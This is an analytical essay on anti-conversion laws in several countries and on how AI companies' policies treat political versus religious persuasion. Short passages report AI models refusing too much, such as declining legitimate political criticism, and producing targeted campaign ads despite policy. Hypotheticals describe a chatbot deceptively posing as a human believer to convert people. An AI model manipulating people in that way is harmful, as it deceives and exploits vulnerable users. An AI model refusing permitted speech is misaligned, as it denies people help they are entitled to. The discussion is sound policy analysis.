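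The Indian ruling upheld laws in two states, Madhya Pradesh and Odisha (then called Orissa). In 1967, Odisha had passed the first such law since independence (Suryawanshi, 2026, *Maharashtra’s anti-conversion law*), and several other states have followed. Uttar Pradesh's 2021 act forbids conversion by force, fraud, "allurement" and similar means. Its definition of allurement includes a better lifestyle and "divine displeasure", so a sermon about hell might count. People who want to convert must notify a magistrate 60 days in advance, and the accused must prove that a conversion was lawful.

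Under the same act, returning to one's immediate previous religion does not count as conversion. This exemption fails the swap test, because if a Hindu becomes a Christian and later a Hindu again, the Christians who persuaded him may have to prove their innocence, while the act doesn't apply to the Hindus who brought him back, whatever methods they used. Bielefeldt considers such preferences for "reconversion" discriminatory.

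Some newer bills mention the internet. In March 2026, the Chhattisgarh assembly passed a bill against conversion through deceit, force, allurement or "digital means", according to News On AIR's *Chhattisgarh Assembly passes Chhattisgarh Freedom of Religion Bill, 2026 by voice vote* (2026). The list oddly puts a medium next to three kinds of wrongdoing. If courts read it literally, they could treat an honest letter as suspect just because the sister sent it by WhatsApp.

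The Hitavada's *Stricter Anti-Conversion Bill passed* (2026) reports that prison terms under the bill are 7 to 10 years for an ordinary offence, 10 to 20 years if the convert is a minor, a woman, a person of unsound mind or a member of certain disadvantaged castes and tribes, and life for mass conversion. Grouping adult women with children implies that women can't judge a religion for themselves.

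A 2025 bill in Uttarakhand would punish people for promoting conversion through social media, messaging apps or any other online medium, which would presumably include a chatbot. Editorji's *Amendments to Uttarakhand anti-conversion law tabled in assembly* reports that the bill would also count "glorifying another religion" as an inducement. Under that definition, it is hard to see how anyone could safely recommend a religion. The governor sent the bill back that December, apparently because of clerical errors, according to The Week's *Uttarakhand governor returns Bill against forced conversion to state govt* (2025).

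Critics say that states use these laws to harass Christians and Muslims. In *Conversion, Surveillance, and the Erosion of Fundamental Rights in Maharashtra* (Soni, 2026), a researcher at the Bombay High Court argues that Maharashtra's new law looks innocuous but violates basic rights. The state's chief minister, Devendra Fadnavis, replies in The Hitavada's *Mah Assembly passes Freedom of Religion Bill* that the law is not directed against any religion and prevents only conversion by force, fraud or inducement. A colleague defends its 60-day notice as a way to check that converts are acting freely.

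The Maharashtra law has a legitimate aim, since everyone has a right not to be forced to convert. But there is little evidence that forced conversion is widespread. One minister claimed to have received more than 100,000 complaints about "love jihad", the allegation that Muslim men court Hindu women in order to convert them. Suryawanshi reports that a committee in the minister's department had apparently found no complaints of forced conversion. Requiring notice before a conversion can also alert the relatives a convert most fears. The first reported case under the law concerns a man accused of pressing his partner, a minor, to change her religion. If he did, she needed protection, but a law against pressuring minors to convert could provide it without making adults explain their faith to a magistrate.

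In October 2025 India's Supreme Court threw out several conversion cases from Uttar Pradesh and warned against using criminal law to harass innocent people. It has yet to decide whether the newer state anti-conversion laws are constitutional. Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court issues notice on plea against Chhattisgarh anti-conservation law* (2026) reports that the court will hear the challenge to Chhattisgarh's law together with those to the laws of Uttar Pradesh and Rajasthan. Goa's government abandoned a similar bill in August 2026 after some of its own legislators and others objected, according to Hindustan Times' *Anti-conversion Bill* (2026). Existing laws are harder to remove. Hirehalli's *Congress dilemma over Karnataka’s anti-conversion Act* (2026) reports that Karnataka's cabinet decided to repeal the state's law more than three years ago, but it remains in force.

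Nepal's law doesn't distinguish between honest and dishonest methods of conversion. The 2015 constitution forbids anyone to convert another person, and the penal code punishes even an attempt with up to five years in prison. A foreigner also faces deportation. An AI should therefore warn someone who wants to write about Jesus to a friend in Kathmandu, as it should warn the man with a cousin in Isfahan.

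### Licensed preaching in Russia and China

Russia and China mainly control who may preach. Under 2016 amendments to Russian law, only people authorised by a recognised religious association may try to win members for it, and the definition of missionary activity covers activity online. In Ossewaarde v. Russia (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an American Baptist whom Russia had fined after he held Bible meetings in his home. Russia had already left the Council of Europe, which the court is part of, so the ruling has had little effect there.

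In China, organisations have needed a licence to provide religious information online since March 2022, and foreign organisations can't get one. Rules from September 2025 allow clergy to preach online only through the platforms of licensed religious bodies, not through personal livestreams or chat groups. That December, the government published draft rules that would bar humanlike chatbots from producing content involving illegal religious activities. A foreign mission's chatbot could therefore break Chinese law even by truthfully answering someone's questions about its religion.

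Licensing gives governments a simple test, but it has nothing to do with whether the preacher is honest. A licensed organisation can manipulate people, and an unlicensed grandmother can be honest when she explains her faith to a neighbour.

### Psychological subjection in France

French law instead focuses on the effect on the recipient. After members of the Order of the Solar Temple died in murders and group suicides in the 1990s, France passed a law in 2001 against abusing a person's weakness. It covers people in "psychological or physical subjection" caused by serious or repeated pressure, or by techniques that can impair judgment. The offence is to exploit that state so that the person does, or fails to do, something that seriously harms them. Signing away a house or refusing cancer treatment could count as serious harm.

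Under this law, prosecutors had to identify such an act or omission. A May 2024 law added the offence of putting or keeping someone in subjection, when this seriously damages their health or leads to a seriously harmful act. Prosecutors can therefore step in when a group has made someone ill but has not yet taken their house. The maximum penalty is three years in prison and a €375,000 fine, rising to five years and €750,000 in some circumstances, including when the offender uses an online service or digital medium.

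The offence doesn't depend on religion, so it applies equally to a sect, a fake therapist and an atheist commune. "Subjection" is nearly as vague as "brainwashing", but the requirement of serious harm excludes ordinary preaching. Persuading a healthy adult to be baptized is not a crime, but it would be a crime for a group to knowingly use a chatbot to press a lonely man every night until he cut off his family and became seriously ill.

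### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act has banned two kinds of manipulation since February 2025. The first ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. A technique falls under it only if it does all of the following:

1. It appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision.
2. It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
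3. It causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The second ban covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It applies only if the system also materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Act's preamble gives extreme poverty and membership of a religious minority as examples of a specific social or economic situation. The European Commission's guidelines exclude loneliness because anyone can experience it, though exploiting it could still fall under the first ban. Grief would probably be treated the same way.

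Both bans apply whether manipulation is the system's objective or only its effect, so good intentions don't exempt a mission. Companies that break the bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

No court seems to have applied these bans to a religious chatbot. The answers below are what the wording appears to imply.

| Chatbot | Manipulation or exploitation? | Significant harm? | Banned? |
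|---|---|---|---|
| Says it is an AI that wants to convert people, and answers visitors' questions | No | No | No |
| Poses as a believer and persuades a man to attend services | Yes, it deceives him | Probably not | Probably not |
| Poses as a believer and persuades a man with diabetes to stop his insulin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tells a destitute refugee that God will punish her unless she donates her last €500 | Yes, it exploits her poverty | Yes | Probably |
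| Poses as a former believer and gets a teenager to tell violent parents that he has left their religion | Yes | Yes, if they are likely to hurt him | Probably |

The second row is the difficult one because the man might say that the deception led him to the wrong religion, and that this is the worst harm he could suffer. A regulator can count lost savings, illness, violence and perhaps serious psychological harm, but not a lost soul. So a chatbot can deceive people into changing their religion without breaking either ban, as long as it doesn't also cause one of the harms a regulator can count.

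Another part of the Act partly fills this gap. Since August 2026, providers have had to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. The chatbot in the fourth request would break this rule with its first message. The group could comply with the rule by adding a notice, without mentioning that it hopes to convert anyone.

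## How rules for AI treat political and religious persuasion

OpenAI and Anthropic forbid some kinds of political persuasion that the law allows, but neither they nor Google, Meta or xAI seem to have published a rule about converting people. Whether that difference makes sense depends on what the political rules are for and what the companies' more general rules already cover.

### A letter to John

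OpenAI's *Model Spec* publicly describes how the company's models should behave. Its 27 October 2025 version forbids content "specifically designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups". This is a root rule, so neither users nor businesses that build on the models can switch it off. The *Model Spec* allows political content for a broad audience, as long as it doesn't exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. For example, a model may write a speech for Candidate X, but not a letter aimed at 32-year-old Black men to convince them to support abortion bans.

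In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a letter that plays on his neighbour John's insecurities to convince John not to support the current mayor. The model should decline and offer to draft a persuasive letter that isn't personally targeted.

Now suppose the user wants to use the same insecurities to get John to join a church, or to leave one. The political rule no longer applies, but several general rules do:

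- OpenAI promises not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation". On a plain reading this covers the letter, but it is a broad commitment without worked examples.
- The model must not demean people for their religion. It couldn't call the members of John's church vermin, but it could tell him that nobody there respects him.
- The model must not give out private information about people. That hardly helps John, because his neighbour already knows his insecurities and can type them in.
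- The model must not help extremist groups that promote violence. OpenAI's example is a pamphlet to convince young people to join ISIS. The rule depends on the violence, so it covers a violent secular movement too and leaves a peaceful church alone.

A model that followed these rules would probably refuse to exploit John's insecurities on behalf of a church. The bigger difference concerns honest letters.

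| Letter | About the mayor | About a church |
|---|---|---|
| Plays on John's insecurities | Refuse | Probably refuse |
| Honest, but written for John in particular | Apparently refuse | Write it |
| Honest, and written for the whole street | Write it | Write it |

The middle row is uncertain for the mayor because the rule mentions only manipulation, but in OpenAI's model answer the AI declines both to target a specific person and to exploit his insecurities. If the rule also forbids targeting a specific person, the AI could help the sister write a warm personal letter inviting her brother to church, but not an equally warm one asking him to vote for the mayor, though it is hard to see why the second letter is worse.

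OpenAI's restriction on tailored political persuasion applies even when the person asks to be persuaded. In another of OpenAI's examples, a 41-year-old father of two daughters is thinking of voting for Candidate X and asks the model to change his mind. The model should give him information relevant to his interests and the general arguments for the other candidate, without tailoring the persuasion to him. OpenAI explains that otherwise anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate.

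That worry also applies to religion. The husband in the second request could present his wife's doubts as his own and ask the AI to settle them. But a rule that stopped him would also stop a lifelong Catholic who sincerely wants to test his faith, and who would learn much more from objections to his own reasons than from a general list. The political rule makes the same tradeoff, blocking some sincere requests to prevent this kind of misuse.

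### The October 2026 version

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026. It groups the rules under five values: models should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, help people choose and act for themselves, and take care over their work and the people it affects. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found the red lines, including the promise about manipulation, unchanged. He considers the new document similar to the old one in practice. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the main changes, and none concerns the rule on political manipulation. This suggests the rule remains, though a summary could leave out a change of wording.

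Some of the changes do apply to religion. Models should approach questions objectively unless the user explicitly asks for a particular perspective, and they shouldn't infer that request from guesses about what the user wants to hear. A model can give the seeker the strongest case for Islam if she asks for it. But if she only asks what Muslims believe about Jesus, it shouldn't start preaching because her earlier chats suggest she is leaning toward Islam.

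OpenAI now describes care as including attention to the circumstances of the people affected, which could include the brother, who isn't in the conversation. The new text also says the model can point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but the decision remains the user's. This is good advice for the case of a sister who wants to bring up her brother's divorce, though it applies to people in general and doesn't depend on a theory of religion.

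### Parties and churches under the usage policies

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) set out what its customers may do, whereas the Model Spec covers the model's own behaviour. The version in force since 20 November bans using OpenAI's products to "manipulate or deceive people" or to exploit their vulnerabilities, on any subject. It names political campaigning, lobbying and election interference as examples, but not religion. It also bans profiling people or inferring sensitive attributes, which would presumably prohibit a church from using ChatGPT to guess which people in its neighbourhood are Muslim.

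OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign may use ChatGPT to help someone draft a speech, but not to decide which voter should receive which message, to run a public chatbot, or to write individualized messages for distribution, "even if a human reviews them before they are sent". The restrictions also ban fake testimonials.

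These rules prohibit far more than manipulation. A party would break them by putting a truthful, clearly labelled chatbot on its website to explain why people should vote for it, whereas a church can run the same kind of chatbot to explain why people should become Christians. If OpenAI extended its campaign rules to religion, no mission could run even an honest outreach chatbot on its models. The volunteer in the third request might not even be allowed to have ChatGPT tailor his one harmless message, about the Thursday bereavement group, to each family.

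OpenAI says it limits campaign uses to give the public, civil society and governments "more time to adapt to AI". People whom missionaries approach could also benefit from more time, so this reason doesn't explain why the rule covers only politics.

OpenAI earlier gave a more specific reason for not allowing campaign applications. In a post quoted by the Mozilla Foundation, it said that it was still working out how effective its tools might be for personalized persuasion, and would not allow these applications "until we know more". In the larger experiments on political issues since then, tailoring messages to personal details added little to their persuasiveness, while the number of facts an AI supplied in conversation seemed to add a good deal. On that evidence, personalized messages are less of a special danger than OpenAI feared, but a chatbot that can keep supplying facts may be a greater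 one. The evidence gives no reason to be concerned about chatbots run by political parties but not those run by churches.

### The other companies

Anthropic used to ban campaign and lobbying content. Since September 2025 its usage policy has allowed ordinary political writing, but it still forbids deceiving voters, faking grassroots movements and using personal profiles to target voters. It also has general bans on predatory practices and supporting violent extremism.

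Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the values the company wants its Claude models to have. It treats Claude's own attempts to influence people separately from requests for help influencing others. When Claude itself tries to influence someone, it may use evidence, argument, and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion, but not methods that bypass the person's judgment. When a user wants help influencing a third person, Claude should consider the harm that could result. A persuasive essay written on request doesn't count as a lie by Claude, because the user knows it doesn't state Claude's own views.

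Under this approach, the letter about the mayor and the letter about the church are both judged by how they would affect John. Under the constitution, Claude should also be a presence that people of different religions and worldviews would have reason to welcome. That is attractive, but it leaves a lot to judgment, so John's neighbour might get help one day and be refused the next.

The remaining companies have shorter rules. The table leaves out religious persuasion because none of the policies has a specific rule on it. Most mention religion only when prohibiting hatred, harassment or profiling based on it.

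| Policy | Political persuasion | Deception or manipulation in general | Violence and extremism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Bans campaigning and lobbying | Bans both | Bans terrorism and violence |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Bans voter targeting and deception | Bans fraudulent and predatory practices | Bans support for violent extremism |
| Google, December 2024 | Bans misleading claims about democratic processes | Bans misleading people | Bans facilitating violent extremism |
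| Meta's Llama 4, April 2025 | No specific rule | Bans deceiving people | Bans promoting violence or terrorism |
| xAI, January 2025 | No specific rule | Tells users to act responsibly and not harm people | Bans promoting serious harm to human life |

The worst of the five requests is the fourth, in which a group wants a chatbot that poses as a human believer. The general rules deal with it quite well, without any need for a rule about religion. OpenAI bans deceit and impersonation, Anthropic requires public-facing chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and Google and Meta forbid passing off AI output as a human's work in order to deceive.

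### Whether models follow the rules

*SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against their developers' published principles. OpenAI's gpt-4.1 complied 79% of the time on average, but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. Anthropic's claude-3-7-sonnet scored 84% against that company's principles at the time. The two scores can't be compared directly because they measure compliance with different rules, and both models are now old. But gpt-4.1's low score on political manipulation, a rule OpenAI had spelled out with examples, suggests that OpenAI's models may also comply poorly with less detailed rules.

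Using an ordinary paid ChatGPT account, the Mozilla Foundation produced personalized campaign ads for a US election in about five minutes, despite OpenAI's policy against them. ChatGPT has changed a great deal since then, but OpenAI still concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

It can also be unclear what counts as breaking a rule. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) re-examined prompts that other researchers had used to test whether models would violate OpenAI's policy on politics. One was a request for persuasive scripts for phoning constituents during a campaign. At the time, the policy banned campaigning, "including generating campaign materials personalized to or targeted at specific demographics". A script for phoning everybody isn't targeted at a demographic,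 so a model that wrote one may not have broken the rule. Two testers could therefore report very different failure rates for the same answers.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment with repeated requests for the letter to John, half involving the mayor and half a church. Researchers could also request honest letters, to see whether models refuse those more often when they are about politics than religion.

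Models can also err by refusing too much. In July 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, published research on models that decline to write political criticism. The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) warns that products built on many major models could be spreading restrictions that reflect some governments' efforts to silence critics. A strict rule on religion could cause the same problem. A man who wants to tell his family why he no longer believes in God might be refused help because a model has learned to treat criticism of religion as dangerous, and he would need that help most in places that punish blasphemy.

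### Political and religious advertising

Lawmakers have also treated politics as a special subject. The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, covers paid messages by or for political actors, and messages designed to influence an election, a referendum or legislation. Each ad needs a label and a notice of who paid, how much, and which vote it concerns. Online, advertisers may target people only with data that those people provided and separately agreed to have used for political ads, and they may not profile people using sensitive data such as religion or political opinion. Sponsors from outside the EU may not pay for ads in the three months before a vote.

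A church's invitation to an Easter service isn't political advertising under this law. If the church pays for ads about a referendum on abortion, it has to follow the law's rules, and so does an atheist association that pays for ads on the other side.

Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU, saying the rules were unworkable or too uncertain. The EU didn't require them to do this, but platforms can drop a kind of message when a law makes it expensive to carry. If religious ads had to meet the same requirements, platforms might drop those too. A new religion with forty members would then lose one of its few ways of reaching people, while a large church would still have its buildings.

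In OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), the company likewise ruled out political ads in ChatGPT for this election cycle.

The advertising platforms' rules on religious ads concern what an advertiser knows about the audience, while their rules on political ads mostly concern who is paying and what the message is. Google doesn't let advertisers target people by religious belief, or by hardships such as divorce and bereavement. Meta removed targeting options related to religious practices in 2022, and it forbids ads that imply knowledge of a reader's religion, so a church couldn't ask, "Are you a lapsed Catholic?" Google's rule on hardship is particularly useful because it would stop missionaries, atheist groups and coffin sellers alike from targeting a widow based on her bereavement.

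Some countries have restricted political and religious advertising on television and radio, and the European Court of Human Rights has been more willing to accept limits on religious ads. In 2001 it ruled against Switzerland, where an animal-welfare group had made a commercial urging people to eat less meat and broadcasters had rejected it as political. Two years later, in Murphy v. Ireland, it upheld a ban that had kept a pastor from using local radio to advertise a film about the resurrection. The judges gave Ireland more discretion because religious ads can offend people's deepest convictions. They also accepted that allowing such ads could favour a dominant church with more money. In 2013, though, the court narrowly upheld Britain's ban on political advertising on television and radio, so the contrast is less sharp than the first two cases suggest.

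### Why politics might need stricter rules

An election result binds everyone. If a campaign manipulates enough of John's neighbours, he gets the mayor they chose even if nobody manipulated him, whereas his neighbours' conversion to Christianity doesn't make him a Christian. Small effects can also change who wins an election. If 20,000 people vote and a chatbot moves one voter in a hundred from one candidate to the other, those 200 people change the margin by 400 votes, which is enough to decide a close contest.

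This is probably the best argument for treating politics more strictly, but it justifies limits on large campaigns much better than limits on single letters. One political letter to John will almost certainly not change who becomes mayor, while one religious letter could change his religion, because that doesn't depend on persuading anyone else.

Elections also happen on a set date, so a false story that spreads the night before a vote can affect the result before anyone has checked it. John, by contrast, can look into a story about a church next month. This difference supports extra rules in the weeks before a vote, like the EU's three-month limit on foreign sponsors, but not restrictions that apply all year, as OpenAI's do. Religious persuaders can also invent deadlines, as the volunteer did when he planned to urge the widow to give her life to Christ by Sunday.

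OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a case of foreign interference in which ChatGPT accounts promoted a supposed expert community based in Israel and an index of countries' "sovereignty" that rated Russia favorably. The operators tried to hide that they were Russian. OpenAI banned the accounts, although the campaign seems to have reached few people.

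Religion is different here because foreign missionaries have always been an ordinary part of Christianity and Islam. A Brazilian who openly preaches in Portugal isn't interfering. Concealment makes foreign influence wrong, and OpenAI's definition of an influence operation includes hiding "the true identity or intentions" of those behind it. A foreign government that secretly ran a network of fake believers would be doing much the same thing as the people who built the index.

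Another argument is based on the special legal protection of religious speech. Political speech also has special protection, which courts often apply more strongly than for any other kind of speech, and neither protection binds a company.

Companies probably also have a less principled reason, which explains the difference between the rules but doesn't justify it. OpenAI lists maintaining its "license to operate" among the goals of the Model Spec. A scandal about a manipulated election would immediately draw scrutiny from legislators and journalists, while a complaint that a chatbot had pestered someone about religion might not even make the local paper.

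### Why religion might need stricter rules

Being tricked into joining a demanding religion can be harder to undo than being tricked into voting for a bad mayor, whom a voter can vote against at the next election. By the time a convert finds out, the religion may have shaped what he eats, whom he married and where his children go to school. If the group shuns people who leave, he could lose all his friends by leaving. Giving up a religion for bad reasons can be just as hard to undo, for example if a woman's parents cut her off over it.

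Some conversions are easy to reverse. Some people leave a religion by doing little more than stopping going to church, and in the Philippine trial the rise in religiosity didn't last. But giving away savings or cutting off a brother is hard to undo, and an AI should be careful with such steps whether the person urging them is a pastor, a party organizer or an investment adviser. Age also matters because many Americans who leave religion do so before they are 18. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17, on the grounds that teenagers have different developmental needs from adults.

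A stronger reason for stricter rules on religious persuasion is that fewer people are in a position to correct it. If a leaflet contains lies about a mayor, her staff, her party and perhaps a local reporter can respond, and voters will probably hear her side before they vote. A pastor may never see a letter to a church member that contains lies about the church. Voters can also compare a mayor's promises with her record, but nobody can check whether a convert was saved. A rule against false claims therefore restricts less of a religious message than of a political one.

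However, refusing to help isn't neutral, because most people get their first religion, or their lack of one, from their parents. If an AI helps a mother teach her son the catechism but won't help his friend argue with him about it when he is 25, it protects the beliefs he grew up with. An AI that helped secular parents pass on their views but refused to help a Muslim friend persuade their adult daughter would protect atheism in the same way. Strict rules on conversion therefore tend to favour beliefs that are already common in a place over those of small religions.

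### Religious nationalism, veganism and effective altruism

Any rule that treats political and religious persuasion differently has to distinguish them. Religious nationalists believe that a nation should be defined or governed by one religion, so for them politics and religion are hardly separate. Suppose an Indian activist asks an AI for a message telling Christian villagers that they can be fully Indian only as Hindus, and inviting them to return to Hinduism. The message mentions no party or election, so it isn't campaigning under OpenAI's usage policies. But it is meant to change a particular group's view of who belongs to the nation, which sounds like a political view under the Model Spec. If the activist deletes the sentence about being Indian, the political rule no longer seems to apply, even though he is asking the same villagers to do the same thing.

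Conversion can also be a political act. In 1956 B. R. Ambedkar, who had led the drafting of India's constitution, became a Buddhist together with several hundred thousand followers. Most of them were Dalits, whom upper-caste Hindus had treated as untouchable, and they left Hinduism largely to reject caste. A student who asks an AI for a letter inviting other Dalits to follow Ambedkar is writing about both the Buddha and equality. It would be absurd for the AI to give her more help if she left out equality.

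Ethical veganism raises a similar problem, though it isn't a religion. A British employment tribunal decided in 2020 that it can be protected as a philosophical belief, much as a religion is. It isn't a full worldview, but it can affect every meal and strain family relationships. It can also become a political issue, as it did in November 2024, when Denver voted on whether to ban slaughterhouses. Under OpenAI's present rules, a vegan group that sent thousands of personalized messages asking people to vote for the ban would be campaigning, but it wouldn't be if it sent the messages a month later and asked people to give up meat.

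Effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited money and time, is even harder to classify. Its student groups recruit at universities, and some of its members pledge a tenth of their income to charity or choose their careers on its advice, which is more than many churches get from their members. It would fall outside a rule limited to religion, but a rule broad enough to include it might also cover careers advisers or running clubs.

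The distinction is still useful despite these cases. It is usually clear whether a message asks for a vote, which is enough for a narrow rule about elections. It is much less clear whether a message is religious, so a good rule about conversion should avoid depending on that judgment.

### Three ways to write the rule

A company could have no rules for particular subjects and rely on its general bans on deception, manipulation and profiling. This is roughly what the companies now do for religion, and it is simple because nobody has to define a religion. The drawback is that the model must work out for itself what counts as manipulation when, for example, someone wants help writing a relative a letter about hell. OpenAI gives a good reason to doubt that this works when it explains why the Model Spec has so many default instructions. A model could in theory derive the answers from higher principles,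 it writes, but doing so on the spot is impractical and makes the model's behaviour less predictable. If a company also dropped its rules for politics, elections would have no protection from large campaigns whose messages are each honest but overwhelm people by their number.

Another possibility is a rule on targeted manipulation that covers every subject. Just deleting the word "political" from OpenAI's rule would be the quickest way to write one, but if the rule also kept the model answer about John, in which the AI won't target a specific person, this would be a mistake. The AI wouldn't help the sister write her honest letter or help someone persuade a friend to see a doctor.

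A better version would name the methods:

> Do not help anyone change what a particular person or group believes by using a false claim, a hidden purpose, or a fear or weakness that has nothing to do with the subject.

This rule protects John equally whether his neighbour is writing about the mayor, a church or atheism, and the neighbour can still write him an honest letter about any of them. Politics would lose some of its present protection, because the rule would allow an honest letter tailored to one voter. A company could keep a separate limit on automated campaigns before elections, where the argument that votes bind everyone is strongest. The rule would also apply to businesses. The AI would refuse to write a gym an advertisement telling divorced men that their children are ashamed of them, and a company that sells its AI to advertisers may not like that. People would still disagree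 about which fears are relevant, as the preacher and the atheist do over whether hell is the subject or a threat.

The last option is a separate rule for religion. A mild version could list things a general rule might miss, such as invented scripture, chatbots that claim to be Jesus, and the danger to a convert in Iran. A strict version could forbid all tailored messages meant to convert someone, as OpenAI apparently does for politics. The strict version would restrict missionary religions far more than those that don't seek converts. It would also have to cover attempts to talk people out of religion, or it would favour atheists. Both versions need a definition of religion, and whoever writes it must decide whether it includes Ambedkar's Buddhists and effective altruists. A law against dishonest conversion can easily be worded to suit the majority, as India's states have shown, and governments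 would press a company that wrote a rule for religion to do the same.

A company can include the useful parts of the mild version as examples under the general rule, next to the letter about the mayor, so they don't need a rule of their own. Two of the examples could be users who want to play on John's insecurities, one to get him into a church and the other to get him out.
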